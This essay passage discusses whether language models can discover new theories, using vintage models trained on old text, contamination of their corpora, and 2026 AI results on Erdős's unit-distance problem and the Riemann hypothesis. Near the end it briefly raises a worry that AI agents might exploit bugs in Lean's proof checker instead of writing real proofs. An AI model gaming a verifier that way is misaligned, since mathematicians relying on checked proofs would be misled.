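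The help in the prompts makes the result harder to interpret. The lift contains the central idea of general relativity, and someone had to know the theory to pick the lift out from everything else a physicist of 1899 might have thought about. Hla also has doubts about the experiment because modern models helped with the post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to answer questions) and judged the answers. A judge model trained on the right theory can pass on part of it through its choices. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers can add at most 10 bits of information that the model didn't have, and further training on those choices puts this information into the model's parameters.

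### talkie

The largest documented vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose that cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything older.

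The researchers first tested how well talkie anticipates the future by calculating how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were according to the model, in bits per byte. The average improbability rose for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A later experiment suggests that curves like this one mainly reflect which sources a model was trained on, rather than how its foresight fades with distance. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Classical Chinese books from before 1840 and tested it on court annals that historians compiled much later. The model's surprise began to rise for events of the 1820s, well before the cutoff, because much of its training material for that dynasty comes from court chronicles that end in 1820. A description of an event in 1960 may likewise surprise talkie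 because it contains unfamiliar names and words, even if the event itself was foreseeable.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie-style models could learn to program. No text from before 1931 contains a computer program in a modern language, so the models had to learn Python from a few example programs in the prompt. They had 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on modern web text, which includes code, did far better, but the vintage models improved slowly and steadily as the researchers used more computing power to train them.

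All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes messages by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f*. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might also come from a cruder rule, such as "for the opposite word, use the opposite sign". Testing the model on a cipher whose decoding takes more than one change would distinguish between the two explanations.

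Even so, the result is evidence against the strictest form of the view that models only look things up. The model wrote a few correct Python programs although its training text contained no Python.

### How capable the models are

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (June 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other vintage models and with two ordinary ones. One test, ARC-Challenge (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), consists of hard multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. In another, the vintage models answered questions about historical events from before their own cutoffs. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question.

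| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | School science | Events before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Machina Mirabilis) | 1900 | 3.3 | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 28.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 51.6% | not tested |

The science scores come from the models before post-training, and the event scores come from the versions that can answer questions. Hla's model did no better than guessing on school science. Its failure to discover quantum mechanics is almost no evidence about whether fitting text can produce new theories, because a model that can't do school science would fail either way.

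These models do poorly partly because the test questions use modern wording. Luo and colleagues had a current model rewrite questions from another test, about everyday activities, in the style of the 1800s. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and TypewriterLM's from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the ordinary models' scores fell. These gains are small compared with the gap between these models and current ones. On questions about the past, *Chronologic* (2026) reports a score of 22.6 for talkie and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a current Google model.

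Poor text quality is another handicap. Software had to turn scans of every page from before 1931 into text, and the usual software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they are AI models and sometimes insert modern facts. Bad scanning probably affects equations more than prose, which would be a particular problem for a test about physics.

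The choice of texts also matters. About 98% of TypewriterLM's training data comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society papers. TypewriterLM and talkie both learned mainly from English texts, which would leave out a good part of what Einstein had to work with. In 1911 much of the important physics was in German, and the geometry he needed was mostly in languages other than English, including a long 1900 paper in French by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita.

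Larger models may overcome some of this. In April, Levine and colleagues were training a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it in the summer. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But in September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) still described talkie in *Time Machine Experiments* as one of the largest models of its kind. Their psychology experiment with talkie used short, structured tasks, partly because the model is less able than current ones to stay coherent in a long conversation. That could be a problem when testing whether such a model can make a discovery like general relativity, which Einstein worked on for eight years.

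Current models may well be strong enough in physics for such a test to be interesting. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. But GPT-6 Astra's training data covers relativity, and telling it to pretend otherwise isn't enough. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that a model told to act as if its knowledge ended earlier still uses later knowledge, especially when the link between that knowledge and the question is indirect. So far, models trained without the later knowledge have been too weak to make the discovery themselves.

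### Later text in old corpora

Developers have also found it hard to keep later information out of a vintage model. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of the laws he had signed. It also had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues had built a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms. An earlier and smaller model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes reproduced the modern scanning notice "Digitized by Google".

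Modern introductions and footnotes in old books cause some of these leaks, and wrong dates cause others. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library catalogue can list later volumes of a serial under the year the serial began, so they pass the filter. This mistake is especially awkward for the Einstein Test, because physicists publish in serials. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798, so a 1920s volume that discussed general relativity could enter the data dated 1798.

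Liu's first attempt at a Chinese corpus went wrong in a similar way. Chinese collections often give no dates, so Liu assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model was supposed to contain no information from after 1840, but when given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in that year, it added the next. Liu then redated the books and removed passages with names that indicated a later date. A search for other signs of later editing still found at least four whole books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924. None of Liu's tests of the model itself had revealed this contamination.

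Tests of the model can easily miss leaks if it remembers little of what it has read. TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or about one event in 1,168. But it did so for only 6.2% of the events before the cutoff, even though its training text should cover nearly all of them. If it remembered leaked events equally well, one correct answer would suggest about 16 leaked events. It probably remembers them less well because fewer documents mention them, so the true number is probably higher. A more capable model will also make better use of a leak. A single paragraph on curved space-time would be useless to GPT-1900, but could be enough for a model already close to general relativity to reach the theory.

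### What a pass or a fail would show

If a vintage model produced general relativity, and a thorough search of its training text found no trace of the theory, this would refute the claim that a system fitted to text can't produce a theory with reach beyond its data. If the training text ended before 1907 and the prompt didn't mention Einstein's lift thought experiment, the result would also refute Zahavy's claim that language models have no mechanism for abduction. It might not satisfy Deutsch, because the testers would have chosen the problem.

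If a model trained only on texts from before a discovery made that discovery itself, Hume's problem of induction would remain unsolved. We would also learn little about the model's reliability unless we knew how many wrong theories it had proposed with the same confidence.

The number of attempts also matters because if a model writes a million theories and a modern physicist picks out general relativity, the physicist has done much of the work. The Einstein Test limits this problem by ending the run when the system asserts a wrong answer. Without later knowledge, a system would have to decide for itself which theory to trust, and predictive accuracy would have helped it little. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks AI systems should be judged on how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain, as well as on how accurate their predictions are.

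A failure would show much less. It wouldn't prove that a model can't form explanations, since nearly every physicist of 1911 had the same literature and also failed to find general relativity. David Hilbert came to its equations at almost the same time as Einstein, but only after Einstein had lectured on the approach in Göttingen. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked out a different theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity, but it gets Mercury's orbit wrong and predicts that gravity doesn't bend light. A model that invented Nordström's theory would fail the Einstein Test despite doing better than almost all physicists of the time.

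Ball's feature concludes that AI is still a considerable distance from a breakthrough like Einstein's. This fairly describes the results so far, but they come from models that can barely answer questions about school science. Keyon Vafa makes a similar point about the study in which a network predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether AI models had yet moved from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

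Smaller discoveries would probably make a better test for now. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions and papers from shortly after talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on the process behind photocopiers. With a few dozen discoveries of varying difficulty, researchers could measure how often a model succeeds and whether larger models succeed more often.

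Researchers could also make more use of an existing control. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computing, on text from today's web. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests, and removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood roughly halved the gap. If the twin can't explain a discovery clearly even after reading about it, we should not expect talkie to make that discovery unaided, and talkie's failure would be no evidence about the limits of induction. Such a failure is informative only if the twin can follow every step of the discovery and talkie still can't find the first one.

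## What AI systems have discovered

Testing models on open problems also rules out contamination. If nobody has the answer, it can't be in the training data, so researchers can test the strongest current models without withholding any text from training. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, with very different amounts of human help.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. A finer grid with spacing 1/√65 gives more pairs, because two points are one unit apart when they differ by 1 step in one direction and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7 (1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65). Each point away from the edge then has 16 neighbours at distance one, which makes about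 8n pairs. With spacing 1/√1,105, each such point has 32 neighbours at that distance.

Erdős chose the spacing to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best upper limit, from 1984, is still about n^(4/3), so the true growth rate is unknown.

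OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide it through proof strategies. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Mathematicians outside the company also checked the proof and wrote a companion paper.

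The grid construction depends on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Here 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives steps in the grid, such as 4 + 7i and 8 − i. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have richer symmetries, and used deep results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew those results well but were surprised that they had consequences for distances in the plane.

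Earlier evidence had favoured Erdős's conjecture. For example, mathematicians had proved that his limit holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, in a certain sense of "most". Someone who generalised from those cases, or from expert opinion, would have expected the conjecture to be true, so the model's answer didn't simply continue a trend in its training data.

### The Riemann hypothesis

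Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easier version. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis is that the actual number differs from this by little more than √n. Up to a million, for example, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, while √n is 1,000.

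On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that spells out each step of a proof so that a program can check it. He released no accompanying paper. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000.

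Claude had far more help than the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and he thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), recalls that he found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steered the project towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. He wrote that after that "Claude far outpaced me".

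The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related theorem about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, and Alpöge says this detail would astonish other mathematicians most.

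Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed what one should check about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives four questions:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks each step?

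The Lean and Mathlib communities reported within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof had passed all four checks. Experts had vetted the statement before the proof existed, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed.

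These checks show that the hypothesis is true but do little to explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one number theorist said the Lean code was the only reason to take Alpöge's announcement seriously. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. By 22 November, the guide had 265 pages and derived the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proved.

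AI companies may announce whichever famous problems happen to be easy for their models. This is a reasonable worry about the Erdős result, which came from a collection of problems. It is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a test of advanced AI long before any model was close to proving it. Mowshowitz reports that a forecasting site still put the expected date of a proof at 2035 just before the announcement.

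### Known methods or new concepts

Critics of curve-fitting can accept both results and say that the models recombined what people had already written. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* noted that the tools in the Erdős refutation were not new, although their use in this area seems to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts added that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer, since such proofs usually need insights that apply to many other problems. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI's advantage comes partly from being able to continue through difficult calculations that would overwhelm a person.

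Work on fluid equations fits this description. In September, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, with significant AI input, proved that the idealised flow of a fluid under a smooth external force can break down in finite time. Tao (2026) described the proof as an extension of a promising approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Their approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the flow's larger movements then amplify them.

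Other researchers see more originality in the Erdős result. Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, said it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sendhil Mullainathan considers it a conceptual advance built from ideas already in the literature. Thomas Bloom asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better, and gave "a moderated yes", because the proof shows that number theory is much more useful for such problems than anyone suspected. Daniel Litt called it the first result by an autonomous AI that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

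These opinions are mostly compatible. Nearly everyone agrees that the parts were old and the connection between them was new, so the dispute is about whether a new connection counts as a new concept. People often get credit for making new connections. In 1986 Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, because one group of papers linked fish oil to the thickness of blood and a separate group linked the thickness of blood to Raynaud's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats this as a new hypothesis that was implicit in the literature but that no single reader had noticed.

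The Erdős result is too narrow to support a general claim about concepts, but it is evidence against the view that a model can only return something between two stored answers. Its use of algebraic number theory does not lie between two known arrangements of points in any obvious sense. The networks that succeeded in the experiments with withheld data also combined familiar parts in new ways, though on a far smaller scale.

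It is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains a new concept. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that on a first look the proof seems to use the full power of modern number theory, and he expects that understanding it will take some time. If the simplified versions contain definitions that mathematicians then use elsewhere, that would be good evidence of a new concept, though Alpöge might deserve much of the credit. King, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that how a machine can invent concepts its designers didn't specify is an unsolved problem.

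### How a proof replaces the induction

A language model's guess about which method will work comes from parameters fitted to earlier text, so Hume's objection to induction applies to it as much as to any other prediction. The objection doesn't apply to a theorem proved by that method, because the proof shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, and Hume accepted demonstrative arguments. People can check the proof even if they don't trust the model.

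Unreliable proposals can therefore lead to reliable results. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's attempted proofs is right. Then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct proof. The difficulty is to identify it. If p is the share of attempts that are right, and q is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts by mistake, then

share of accepted attempts that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)q),

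provided that the verifier accepts every correct proof. With p at one in a thousand, a reader who misses 1% of wrong proofs will accept a pile of which only 9% are right. If the verifier errs once in a million times, the figure is 99.9%. This is a form of Popper's conjecture and refutation, except that a proof checker can establish a conjecture as well as reject it.

The history of prime numbers shows why mathematicians insist on proof. The estimate of 78,627 primes up to a million is slightly too high, and so are estimates from the same formula at every other large number anyone has checked. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula's estimates are too low infinitely often. The first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large for anyone to count the primes up to it.

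Some induction remains in people's trust in the checkers. Aaronson points out that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed retraction so far, while several without one have. That argument relies on past performance, and conditions changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and a worry that AI agents might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unprompted, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, and anyone who runs the checker also relies on the computer working properly.

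A checker also verifies only the formal proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with the solution does not correspond to the written proof. The formal proof can be correct even if the written argument has a gap, so a reader who wants to learn from the written argument still has to check it.

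### Hypotheses that need an experiment

Whether a drug works doesn't follow from axioms, so a proof checker can't verify it. A language model can derive a hypothesis from what people already know about a disease, but someone has to make new observations to find out whether it is right. Those observations are also more likely than a proof to support a false hypothesis. If a test accepts 5% of false hypotheses, and one hypothesis in a thousand is true, about 2% of the accepted ones will be true. To raise that share, researchers have to repeat the experiments or start with hypotheses that are more likely to be true.

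King credits a robot called Adam with the first discoveries a machine made through its own cycle of hypothesis and physical experiment. Adam studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. It kept several competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran these with laboratory robots and used the results to revise each hypothesis's probability. But Adam represented its hypotheses in logic, so its success is little evidence of what models fitted to text can do.

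Robin, a system that the research organisation FutureHouse built from language models, is a more relevant case. It proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by making certain cells at the back of the eye clear away more debris. It then suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. People carried out the experiments, which confirmed that the drug increased the clearing of debris in cultured cells. Only a clinical trial can show whether it helps patients.

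The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, shows how such a process can go wrong. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, and a trained model helped to interpret the X-ray patterns used to identify the products. Other chemists re-examined the patterns and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The experiments were real, but the lab relied partly on a fitted model to check the results, and it counted products as successes that it should have rejected.

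### Choosing what to test

When experiments are slow and expensive, a scientist can't test 5,000 hypotheses and keep the one that passes, so they have to judge in advance which ideas deserve a test. King thinks people are still better than machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

If King is right, one likely reason is the feedback available in training. A developer can reward a model for millions of proofs that a checker accepts, but it can take years to learn whether a research project was worth doing, and nobody learns whether the unfunded projects would have been.
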